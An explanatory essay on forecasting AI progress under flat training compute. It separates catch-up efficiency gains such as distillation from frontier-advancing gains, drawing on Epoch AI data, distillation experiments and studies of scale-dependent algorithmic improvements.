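# How fast frontier AI would improve if training compute stopped growing, counting only gains that advance the frontier

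## Effective compute and the question of flat compute

Effective compute combines two sources of AI progress into one number that forecasters use: the amount of computation used to train a model, and how efficiently the training method turns that computation into capability. In training, a developer adjusts the internal numbers of a model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, until the model predicts its example data well. The number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), is the model's physical training compute. For the leading language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Methods and data improved over the same years, so a given amount of computation now produces a more capable model.

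Forecasters often project AI progress by extrapolating the growth of effective compute. The physical part of that growth depends on chips, electricity and money, and it might slow or stop. Further progress would then have to come from software improvements alone. Many published rates of improvement in training efficiency measure how much less computation is needed each year to match a capability that some model already has, so they don't directly show how fast the best models would improve. Reproducing last year's best model with a tenth of the computation is useful to many people, but it does not by itself produce a better model. Forecasts of the most capable systems need the growth that would remain at the frontier, meaning the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. Forecasts of transformative AI, which would affect the world about as much as the industrial revolution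 did, need the same information.

### The arithmetic

Write C for physical training compute and A for the efficiency of current methods relative to those of some reference year. Effective compute is the product:

E = C × A

If A is 10, a training run of 10^25 FLOP with today's methods does as well as a run of 10^26 FLOP with the old ones. The compute-equivalent gain of the new methods is the factor by which compute would have to rise under the old methods to match them, which here is ten.

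Two OpenAI researchers, Hernandez and Brown (2020), proposed an early version of the idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They compared the efficiency of training the leading models of 2018 with that of scaling up 2012 methods to the same capability. In this comparison, the 2012 methods could be given more compute, larger models, more data and some tuning, but no new ideas. The largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and the compute needed to match a well-known image classifier had fallen 25-fold, so they multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. Researchers will always have to infer A, because nobody trains the giant old-style models that such comparisons require, and different ways of inferring it give different numbers.

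Since E is the product of C and A, log E = log C + log A, and yearly growth rates add when measured in logs. If physical compute grows 4.5× a year and software efficiency grows 3×, effective compute grows 13.5×. In orders of magnitude (factors of ten), compute contributes 0.65 a year and software 0.48, so software accounts for 42% of the total of 1.13. If C stays flat, effective compute grows only 3× a year, and a tenfold increase takes about twenty-five months instead of just under eleven.

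Logarithms are the right scale because capability tends to rise by a similar amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a simplified example in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025): a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If capability follows this pattern, losing 58% of the yearly growth in log effective compute means losing about 58% of the yearly progress.

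Software's historical share depends on the field and the period. In Hernandez and Brown's figures, it is only about 20% of the logarithmic growth. For language models the share looks larger. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that between 2014 and 2023 software gains were about 22,000× and physical compute grew about a million-fold. Together these multiply to 22 billion, and software's share is again 42%. The paper warns against relying on the 22,000× figure, which comes from extending a yearly rate over nine years, because no comparison in its data showed a gain of even 10,000×.

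The formula also assumes that A is the same for small and large runs, which matters a lot once C stops growing. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain changes with the size of the run, and usually grows with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as the training run is large enough to exploit them. In that model, capability eventually stagnates once compute stops growing, however good the algorithms become. To the extent that real improvements behave this way, part of the 3× in the worked example depended on compute, and holding C flat would reduce it too.

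### Catch-up gains and frontier-advancing gains

Suppose the largest training run in the world used 10^26 FLOP and produced a model that scores 60 on some test, the best score so far. A year later, two teams each match that score using only 10^25 FLOP. One team used distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of the existing one. The other found a better architecture. A measure of the training compute needed to score 60 will show a tenfold improvement in both cases.

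Suppose each team then gets 10^26 FLOP. If the new architecture works as well at that size, its run is equivalent to 10^27 FLOP under the old method, and the model scores more than 60. The distilling team has no stronger model to learn from, so the extra compute raises its score little beyond 60. Both teams achieved a catch-up gain, which reduces the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Only the new architecture also produced a frontier-advancing gain, which lets a run of the largest existing size exceed the best existing model.

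*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) drew a related distinction in studying who benefits from cheaper training. It described performance as a function of the training budget, a curve that shifts as methods improve. The shift has an "access effect", since a given performance costs less, and a "performance effect", since a given budget achieves more. In the paper's model the whole curve shifts, so the developer with the largest budget always gains too and keeps its lead. Distillation does not fit this model, because it shifts the curve only up to the teacher model's performance.

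Holding the budget fixed does not isolate frontier progress either. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025 trained with the same amount of compute. The newer model does substantially better on a broad test of academic knowledge. This is a performance effect, and Ho derives a gain of 2× to 5× a year from comparisons of this kind. But gpt-oss-20b, unlike GPT-3, was not near the frontier when it was released, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement a developer could have achieved if larger models had not already existed.

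Most real gains combine progress that advances the frontier with progress that only makes existing models easier to match. The remaining share is the part of a quoted gain that advances the frontier, calculated as the logarithm of the frontier-only yearly gain divided by the logarithm of the quoted yearly gain. If the compute needed to match existing models falls 10× a year, but the largest training runs would gain only 3×, the remaining share is log 3 / log 10, or 48%.

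The frontier rate could be higher than the catch-up rate. Hernandez and Brown argued that measurements of catch-up miss the most important advances, because measurement starts only after someone has first reached a capability. They gave the example of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. Scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, to the same level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more, and no catch-up statistic includes that saving. They concluded that their 25-fold figure was probably too low for the most advanced systems. Because this is a thought experiment about rare breakthroughs and not a measured yearly rate, it is weak evidence about an ordinary year. But it does mean that the definitions alone can't determine the gap between the two rates, and that evidence is needed.

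### The rates that people quote

Four estimates of yearly efficiency gains come up repeatedly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is close to 3× a year. They looked only at pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. In January 2025, Amodei guessed about 4× a year, after citing a 2020 estimate of 1.68× from Amodei's former team at OpenAI. The 1.68× figure matches the 16-month doubling time that Hernandez and Brown found. Ho's 2026 literature survey estimates 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. It counts all training compute, including post-training, the later stage that now involves much reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI's survey includes a 2025 estimate of 20× by Aaron Scher, based on the falling training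 compute of models that reach the same benchmark scores.

| Source | Yearly gain | What it measures | Software's share of growth if compute grows 4.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | Fall in pre-training compute to match a fixed level of text prediction | 42% |
| Amodei | about 4× | An informed guess at the shift in the training cost curve | 48% |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 10× (80% range 2× to 50×) | Fall in all training compute, post-training included, to match a capability | 60% |
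| Scher, in the Epoch AI survey | 20× (80% range 2× to 200×) | Fall in training compute to match existing models on benchmarks | 67% |

The last column assumes that each rate applies in full at the frontier. Even with that assumption, Ho's range alone would put software's share anywhere between 32% and 72%. Ho acknowledges that the number is uncertain and might change from day to day. The error bars on the survey's pre-training estimates run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Training compute is often secret, benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, and there is too little public data on post-training to work out a trend.

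Amodei's updated guess of 4× may include gains from hardware and from how efficiently software runs on it, both of which the 1.68× estimate left out. If it does, multiplying it by the growth of physical compute counts some of the hardware progress twice. On the other hand, Amodei is the only one of these people who runs a frontier company, and he writes in the essay that such companies spend efficiency gains on smarter models rather than on cheaper copies of old ones. A "compute multiplier" of 2 lets a company get for $50 million what used to cost $100 million, and the company then spends the $100 million anyway. Gains spent this way advance the frontier, but the description doesn't show how much of the 4× they make up.

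A high catch-up rate is the right number for some purposes. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year to show that a legal threshold on training compute must keep falling to cover dangerous models. A regulator setting that threshold cares about what a small cluster of chips can reproduce by any method. The same 60× would badly mislead anyone estimating how fast the best model improves under the cap.

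### What exactly is flat

"Flat compute" can mean no growth in the largest training run, in a company's total research compute, or in the world's stock of AI chips. One of these can grow while another stays flat, because the run that produces a released model uses only a small part of its developer's compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) put the final runs at 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Much of the rest is experiment compute, used to test research ideas, and some is used to generate training data and to train models that are never released.

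A company could therefore freeze the size of its largest run and still multiply its experiments. It could also freeze its research budget and, for a time, keep growing its final run. At OpenAI's 2024 proportions, the final run could grow roughly tenfold before it used the whole budget, which would take about seventeen months at 5× a year. A company can also change the share of its compute that goes to research. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving its users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so it could free up more for research by serving fewer users.

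If training compute stops growing, the rate of frontier progress depends largely on whether experiment compute stops growing too. If experiment compute keeps growing, researchers can keep testing more ideas, or test them at larger sizes, and A is more likely to keep rising at its old pace. If it also stops, slower growth in C may slow the growth of A.

The world's stock of chips is the hardest of these quantities to freeze. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. Total chip sales through the end of that year were about 20 million Nvidia H100 equivalents, which implies that about 13 million were sold in 2025. If sales then stayed at 13 million a year and no old chips were retired, the stock would still grow by about two thirds in the first year and 40% in the second. With flat spending, it would grow faster, because performance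 per dollar has risen by an estimated 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's dashboard.

### Why compute might stop growing

Compute is growing fast. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You report in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. The rate was roughly 6× in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a surge of buying. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Flat compute is thus a counterfactual, used mainly to separate the contribution of software from that of scale. There are also practical reasons to take a slowdown seriously, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts AI progress under one.

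One reason is construction time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that each further tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. A company that needs less than $30 million worth of compute can rent it almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, and building a data center that costs a few billion dollars takes one or two years. At around $300 billion, the company would need new chip factories, which take four or five years to build. Investors are also unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion all at once. They would rather fund a tenfold expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next, and each wait gets longer as the projects grow.

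Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2× a year. Simple extrapolation gave a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and accounting for lead times delayed it to about 2035. That implies average growth of roughly 1.5× a year over the decade, which is markedly slower but far from flat. The argument applies more to a company's total stock of compute than to its largest training run, which could keep growing 5× a year for another year or two by using a larger fraction of the stock.

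There are reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days. Projects of that scale typically take one or two years, and a government that wanted faster construction might shorten other projects too. OpenAI has also exceeded the extrapolation so far. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple the figure for 2025.

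Training time also limits the size of the largest run. The length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, and longer runs account for around a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, and expects frontier developers to reach that length around 2027. After that, developers would need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

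Cost may be the firmer constraint. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing their compute faster than the industry, which is possible only while other users have chips they can take over. Epoch AI's article on the frontier labs assumes that the two start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than the total, and sustaining 4× a year would require the industry's capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The article considers that feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Money is already tight by one measure. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on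 course in June 2026 to exceed their operating cash flow within months.

Delays and costs of this kind would slow the growth of compute without ending it. A legal cap could immediately limit the largest training run to a fixed size. If the cap applied only to training runs above a threshold, companies could still expand their experiments. *The Closing Window* recommends lowering the cap as methods improve, which would shrink the largest permitted run from year to year.

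## Why catch-up gains stop at the frontier

Anson Ho points out that the usual definition of effective compute does not work for distilled models. If the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation does not let developers reach higher capabilities with the same 10^25 FLOP, but the definition treats the compute saved by distillation as if it had also made the largest run bigger.

The compute saved by distillation depends on whether the original model's training is counted. DistilBERT, a small model distilled from Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance and took about 3% of its training compute. Efficiency statistics usually count only that 3%, which makes the gain more than thirtyfold. But if BERT took 100 units of compute to train, a developer who starts with neither model needs 103 units to get DistilBERT, which performs slightly worse than BERT.

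### An illustrative model

This toy model illustrates the accounting and is not based on data. Let C be the compute of the largest training run and c the compute of a follower's smaller run. Let A be the frontier-advancing gain, which both developers get, and D the catch-up gain. Let F be the frontier, measured in effective compute.

Follower: min(c × A × D, F)

Leader: C × A, which is also F

D does not affect the leader's result because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Suppose the leader has 10^26 FLOP and the follower has 10^25, both budgets stay flat, and A and D each grow 3× a year.

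| Year | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage | Compute needed to match the year-0 frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 10× | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 9.0 × 10^25 | 3.3× | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 9.0 × 10^26 | 8.1 × 10^26 | 1.1× | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 2.7 × 10^27 | none | 1.4 × 10^23 |

The last column falls ninefold a year, but the best model improves 3× a year. A forecaster who took the column's fall as the growth of effective compute would wrongly expect the best model to improve 9× a year. The follower reaches the ceiling in the third year, and from then on it also improves only 3× a year.

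The ninefold rate alone does not determine A. If A is 9 and D is 1, the leader reaches 9 × 10^26 after a year. If A is 1 and D is 9, the leader stays at 10^26, and the follower reaches that level in the second year and stops improving too. Both cases produce the same catch-up statistic in the first year, but the remaining share is 100% in the first case and zero in the second.

The formula assumes followers have immediate access to the frontier, which overstates their access. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a company that instantly knew how a rival's new model worked would still need perhaps three months to train its own. The leader can also keep its strongest model private, and then followers can only catch up to the best model they can use. If a legal cap forced everyone to train models smaller than existing ones, D would matter for the leader as well.

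The formula also fails if a follower finds better methods than the leader's. According to the Epoch AI essay, this is the only way a company with less compute can pass the frontier, while copying methods and training on a rival's outputs mainly help it catch up. Catching up makes overtaking easier, since a company level with the leader needs only a small improvement of its own. But according to the essay, companies with a tenth of the compute probably won't innovate faster, because they can run fewer experiments and can't pay researchers as much.

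### Efficiency and diffusion

In the basic model of Pilz and colleagues, which has no D, the largest investor keeps its lead. With the numbers above and D fixed at 1, the follower would reach the leader's starting point in 2.1 years, but the leader would still be ten times ahead. If D also grew 3× a year, the follower would close the gap completely in that time.

Two of their qualifications matter more when compute is flat. Leading companies have widened their advantage by spending more, and investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. Without that growth, a lead has to come from better methods, which companies increasingly keep secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023.

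They also qualify their claim for tasks that have a maximum score. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further efficiency gains barely help the leader, and followers catch up. This ceiling is fixed, unlike F, which rises whenever the leader improves.

Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, so some of the apparent catching up might come from tuning to well-known tests. These lags are only weak evidence for a ceiling on distillation, because many open-weight developers also have far less compute and would probably trail anyway.

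### How firm the ceiling is

Experiments on distillation provide a more direct test. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and measured how well each model predicted text. Distillation never beat ordinary training when given enough data or compute. It was more efficient only when the student's compute was below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and the teacher either already existed or had other uses. When the compute budget included training the teacher, the best student always did worse than a model trained directly. This last result applies to a leader that wants a stronger teacher, because it has to use its own compute to train one.

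In the same experiments, some students outperformed their teachers, so the ceiling is not perfectly sharp. A leader under flat compute also already has one teacher, its own previous model. If its next run falls below the threshold, learning partly from that model could beat starting afresh with the same compute, which would put D for the leader somewhat above 1. It is hard to say how far above, because the students learned only from their teachers' predictions, on English web text, at sizes far below the frontier. The benefit also has limits, since a stronger teacher sometimes produced a worse student.

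*Solving Without Stopping (2026)* distilled reasoning from an 8-billion-parameter model into three smaller ones by having the teacher score the students' own attempts at mathematics problems. When the models answered without extended reasoning, the students reached 92%, 74% and 55% of the teacher's accuracy, in order of size. The shortfall is unsurprising because the students were smaller than the teacher.

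A second limit in that study is that distillation mostly made occasional successes more reliable. Before distillation, the researchers gave each student 32 or 48 attempts per problem and recorded the share of problems it solved at least once. After distillation, the student's average accuracy on a single attempt was still below that share in all 27 combinations of training route, size and benchmark. Problems that the student had not solved in any of those earlier attempts contributed at most an eighth of the improvement.

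Larger models show a similar pattern. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 79.8% on a competition mathematics test, while Epoch AI lists scores between 28.9% and 72.6% for four smaller models distilled from it. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning (2025)* treats it as established that the teacher's ability limits the student's. According to *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training (2026)*, a student that equals or beats a fixed teacher on some problems may start to receive misleading feedback, because the teacher can penalize solutions that work.

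Setting D to 1 for the leader is therefore a reasonable approximation for distillation from existing models, but it would be wrong to do the same for every source of efficiency.

### Which gains reach the leader

| Source of efficiency | Helps followers match a known capability | Helps the best model at flat compute |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from existing models | Yes | Little |
| Copying known methods | Yes | Only if the leader does not use them yet |
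| Architecture and optimizers | Yes | Yes |
| Better data | Yes | Partly; the size is in dispute |
| Hardware-specific tuning | Yes, in cost and time | Up to a ceiling |

Developers can copy a leader's advances quickly. Working only from high-level details, a small academic team came fairly close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. This copying doesn't improve the leader's model. But the frontier does advance when a leader copies a follower, for example by adopting a method that DeepSeek invented.

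Gains from a better architecture or optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training) belong in A, but their size can depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* observes that many past pre-training improvements were scale-dependent. Such improvements favor the leader, whereas distillation favors followers.

Algorithmic improvements that save more compute at larger scales inflate historical rates of progress. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) imagines that switching to the Transformer, the architecture of today's language models, saves ten times as much compute at 2025 sizes as it did at 2018 sizes. A statistical study could then record tenfold progress over those seven years even if nobody had changed the algorithm again. If training compute stopped growing, the leading developer would keep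 the savings it already had, but those savings would stop increasing.

Data is the hardest source to classify. Ho suspects that most software progress has come from better data, and Byrnes argues that better data almost certainly improves the best models, since companies would not otherwise pay experts billions of dollars a year to produce it. But "better data" can also mean text generated by a stronger model, which is a form of distillation, whereas filtering web pages, hiring experts and building practice tasks for reinforcement learning don't require a stronger model. Companies rarely disclose how much each contributes, so outsiders can't easily divide a measured data gain between A and D, though experiments at equal compute can measure parts of that gain.

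Hardware-specific tuning gets more useful work out of chips, for example by reducing the time they spend waiting for data. Byrnes argues that these gains have a ceiling, because chips can't run above their maximum speed and a number can't take up less than one bit. A commenter on the essay lists the share of peak speed that large training runs achieved: 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and about 40% for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024. From 40%, perfect tuning would give a one-time speedup of 2.5 times. If flat compute means a fixed number of operations performed, tuning adds nothing, because the extra operations already count as compute.

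Much of this tuning only offsets problems caused by growth. In one of Byrnes's examples, a company buys more chips, its utilization drops from 60% to 40%, and engineers work to bring it back to 60%. The 1.5× gain they might report only restores the earlier utilization. If the company's cluster stopped growing, little of this work would be left, and the engineers could do something else.

Byrnes claims no expertise in training language models, and commenters dispute parts of the essay. One argued that distillation gives a large saving in compute only once, when developers first adopt it, after which small models should improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes answered that a better teacher produces a better student of the same size, so the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Both can be right, because the fall depends on teachers continuing to improve. If the frontier stopped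 moving, distillation would eventually stop producing further savings.

### Gains from different years may not multiply

Even gains that help the leader may not accumulate as the formula assumes. Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI scaling, compares algorithmic progress to a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after. The farm does not end up growing a thousand times as much fruit. Cheaper hardware keeps helping whatever developers train, but Nesov argues that most algorithmic gains apply only to the models and tasks that matter at the time.

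Suppose efficiency rises 3× a year, and half of each year's gain in log terms lasts while the other half expires after a year. After three years, the lasting parts multiply to 5.2×, and the newest temporary part brings the total to 9×. Simple compounding would give 27×. Assuming simple compounding would hardly affect a one-year forecast, but it would make a ten-year forecast badly wrong.

Nesov gives data filtering as one example. Strict filtering helps a small model, but a larger model needs more text and may have to use text the filter removed. Another example is post-training data that raises weak models' benchmark scores but contributes little to later, stronger models. Some apparent gains are measurement errors. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model's weights, toward the end of training. Nesov cites a comparison in which an apparent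 2× gain disappeared once the researchers did this.

Several important algorithmic gains did survive at larger scale and still help today's frontier models. Transformers still beat the networks they replaced. Developers still use the corrected balance between model size and data that researchers found in 2022, as well as mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of a model for each piece of text. Reinforcement learning for reasoning will probably last too. Nesov accepts that some gains compound and wants forecasters to treat them separately, so the disagreement is about how large the lasting gains are.

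Flat compute would weaken part of Nesov's argument, because a filter that works at today's largest size would keep working if that size never changed. But if models come to learn most of their useful skills through reinforcement learning, methods that only improve text prediction will contribute less, whether or not compute grows.

### Indirect benefits of catch-up gains

Copies of existing models that take less compute to run might still help the leader by freeing compute for research. Out of every 100 units of compute, a company with roughly OpenAI's proportions would use 50 to serve users, 45 for experiments and other research, and 5 for the final training run. If distilled models halve the compute needed to serve the same users, the company frees 25 units. Moving these to research other than the final run could increase it from 45 to 70 units, or about 1.6×.

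How much this adds to A depends on how strongly research relies on compute. If the yearly log gain rose in proportion to research compute, a rate of 3× would become 5.5×; if it rose with the square root of research compute, the rate would become 3.9×. Both figures are probably too high, because cheaper service tends to attract more use. The company could put all 25 units into the final run and make it six times larger, but then training compute would no longer be flat. If experiment compute is fixed as well, this channel adds nothing.

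Distilled copies can also reduce the compute that experiments need. Ho points out that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2. Once distillation produces small models with the skills of much larger ones, researchers can test reinforcement learning methods on them. If half of a fixed experiment budget goes to such tests and each comes to need a fifth as much compute, the same budget covers three times as many experiments overall. The gain in useful results would be smaller, because many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale," according to Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

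Efficiency gains help reinforcement learning more directly when they reduce the compute needed to run the frontier model itself. Suppose 30% of a training run's compute goes to generating practice attempts, and a new design halves the compute each attempt needs. The developer can then generate twice as many attempts, which would otherwise have required a run 1.3 times the size. A distilled copy that needs less compute does not have this effect, because practice on the copy improves only the copy, not the frontier model.

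A more serious objection is that a model can learn from its own work. It might solve a hard problem only after long reasoning or many attempts. Training on the successful solutions lets it solve similar problems more easily and then attempt harder ones. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* describes an early version of this method, called STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning, keeps the cases that reach the correct answer and trains on them.

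In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation (2026)*, a model learns from a version of itself, and this teacher improves during training. The student's final accuracy was well above the initial teacher's. The method is therefore not limited by the capabilities of existing models, even though its name includes "distillation".

Such gains belong in A. They don't depend on a stronger model. The new information comes from extra computation and often from checking answers, and the leader can do both. But these methods use up part of a fixed compute budget. If a developer has 10^26 FLOP and spends 20% of it generating and checking solutions, 8 × 10^25 FLOP remain for the rest of training, so the method needs a gain of more than 1.25× to be worthwhile. Studies that count only the final training operations would leave out that 20%, and total compute could keep growing while the budget appeared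 flat.

It is also unclear how long a model can keep improving this way. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports measurable gains from repeated self-distillation without new data, but only up to a point, and finds self-improvement most powerful where answers are easy to check, as they often are in mathematics and programming. A leader with flat compute might therefore keep advancing in those fields for some time while improving much more slowly at work whose quality is hard to judge.

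## Training experiments that compare old and new methods at equal compute

Training models with old and new methods on equal amounts of compute lets researchers measure some of the gains that advance the frontier. None of the models are trained on a stronger model's outputs, so distillation can't inflate the result. But the experiments are small, because retraining outdated models costs money and has no commercial use. They use between about 10^15 and 10^19 FLOP, while the largest training runs now use about 10^26.

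### Testing improvements one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000× gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They ablated a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach the same loss (its error in predicting text).

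Most replacements made little difference. A newer activation function, the simple formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, gave a gain of 1.17×. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×, and newer learning-rate schedules gave less than 1.05×. Rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it and replacing the older SGD optimizer with one from the Adam family gave larger gains of 1.87× each.

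The gains also overlapped. When the researchers reverted four components at once, they measured a combined gain of only 1.33×, compared with the 3.43× predicted from the separate results. The old components probably worked better with each other than with modern ones. Adding up the gains claimed for each invention would overstate progress even more, because papers that introduce an improvement tend to report larger gains than later comparisons find.

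The researchers also compared their modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of network behind the best language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory, whereas a Transformer relates all the pieces of a passage to each other directly. At about 10^15 FLOP, the Transformer needed 6.28× less compute. For changes they could not test, the researchers took rough figures from other studies: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplied together, these four gains come to about 60×, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

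### How a gain can grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing factor by training LSTMs and Transformers at eight sizes each, up to 11 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. The Transformer's advantage grew as the models improved, from 6.28× at a loss of 5.3 to 26× at a loss of 4.4.

The reason lies in how quickly each method benefits from more compute. Loss tends to fall toward a floor, which exists because nobody can predict text perfectly. The part above the floor roughly follows a power law:

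Old method: loss − floor = k / C^a

New method: loss − floor = m / C^b

Here k, m, a and b are constants found by experiment. Suppose a developer trains a model with the new method and compute C. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute that the old method would need, and dividing that by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

Gain = (k / m)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If a and b are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every level of compute. If b is 1.3 times a, the gain grows with C^0.3, so it doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. A gain of 10× at 10^18 FLOP then becomes more than 300× at 10^23 FLOP with no change to the method.

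This makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers that all use the same methods. Their efficiency appears to rise 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all when measured against ordinary Transformers, assuming mixture-of-experts gives a 2× gain at every size. A company that already uses Transformers and can't add compute would see no rise in efficiency.

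Gundlach and colleagues used calculation to identify one other strongly scale-dependent change, the switch to a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Under the earlier rule, published in 2020 by OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, a DeepMind team showed with a model called Chinchilla that model size and the amount of text should grow by about the same factor.

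Gundlach and colleagues assumed that Chinchilla's loss formula is correct and calculated how much compute the Kaplan rule wastes. The two rules perform about equally well near 10^20 FLOP. Switching to Chinchilla's rule gives a compute gain of 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and nearly 10× at 2 × 10^23. Extending the formula to 10^26 FLOP gives a gain of roughly 100×, so the correction would look like rapid, continuing progress when measured against a Kaplan baseline.

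The smaller improvements, by contrast, barely changed how fast models improved as compute grew. A Transformer with four modern components improved at nearly the same rate as one with their older equivalents, and Transformers trained with Adam improved at nearly the same rate as those trained with SGD.

### Extrapolating to the frontier

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, their estimate of the 2025 frontier based on the trend in notable models. At that size, they estimate a total gain of 21,400× over an LSTM. The switch to Transformers trained by the Kaplan rule contributes 846×, and the Chinchilla correction nearly 10×. Together, these two changes make up 91% of the total gain in log terms. Everything else, including mixture-of-experts, contributes about 2.5×. In the abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they report a similar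 share, with scale-dependent changes accounting for close to 90% of the logarithmic gain by 2023.

The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The estimate extrapolates from there to an assumed frontier with a million times as much compute. If the true gain grew with C^0.3 instead of C^0.4, the estimate at that frontier would be too high by a factor of four.

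LSTMs might also scale better than the curves suggest. Developers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and have hardly tried with LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this and cite SGD, an optimizer that researchers long considered much worse than Adam for Transformers until someone found settings that made it nearly as good. Their Transformer results are better supported, because loss fell with compute at a rate that agrees with an independent study.

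Estimates for models of 2017, an intermediate size, partly check the extrapolation. The extended curves give the Transformer an advantage of about 91× at that size, while Ho and colleagues estimated 60×. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimated 20× to 50× from the translation results in the original Transformer paper, where the base Transformer beat the best earlier English-to-German system with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10^19. The extrapolation may therefore already be somewhat too high at 2017 sizes, but all three estimates of the Transformer's gain are far larger than 6×.

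### Yearly rates depend on the start year

At a fixed 10^18 FLOP, the total gain is about 155×, compared with 21,400× at the assumed frontier. Holding compute at that size therefore removes about half of the progress in log terms. Converting these totals to yearly rates requires a start year, and the published accounts use different ones.

| Total gain | Compute | Period | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
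| 21,400× | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 2017–2025 | 3.5× |
| 6,930× | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2012–2023 | 2.23× |
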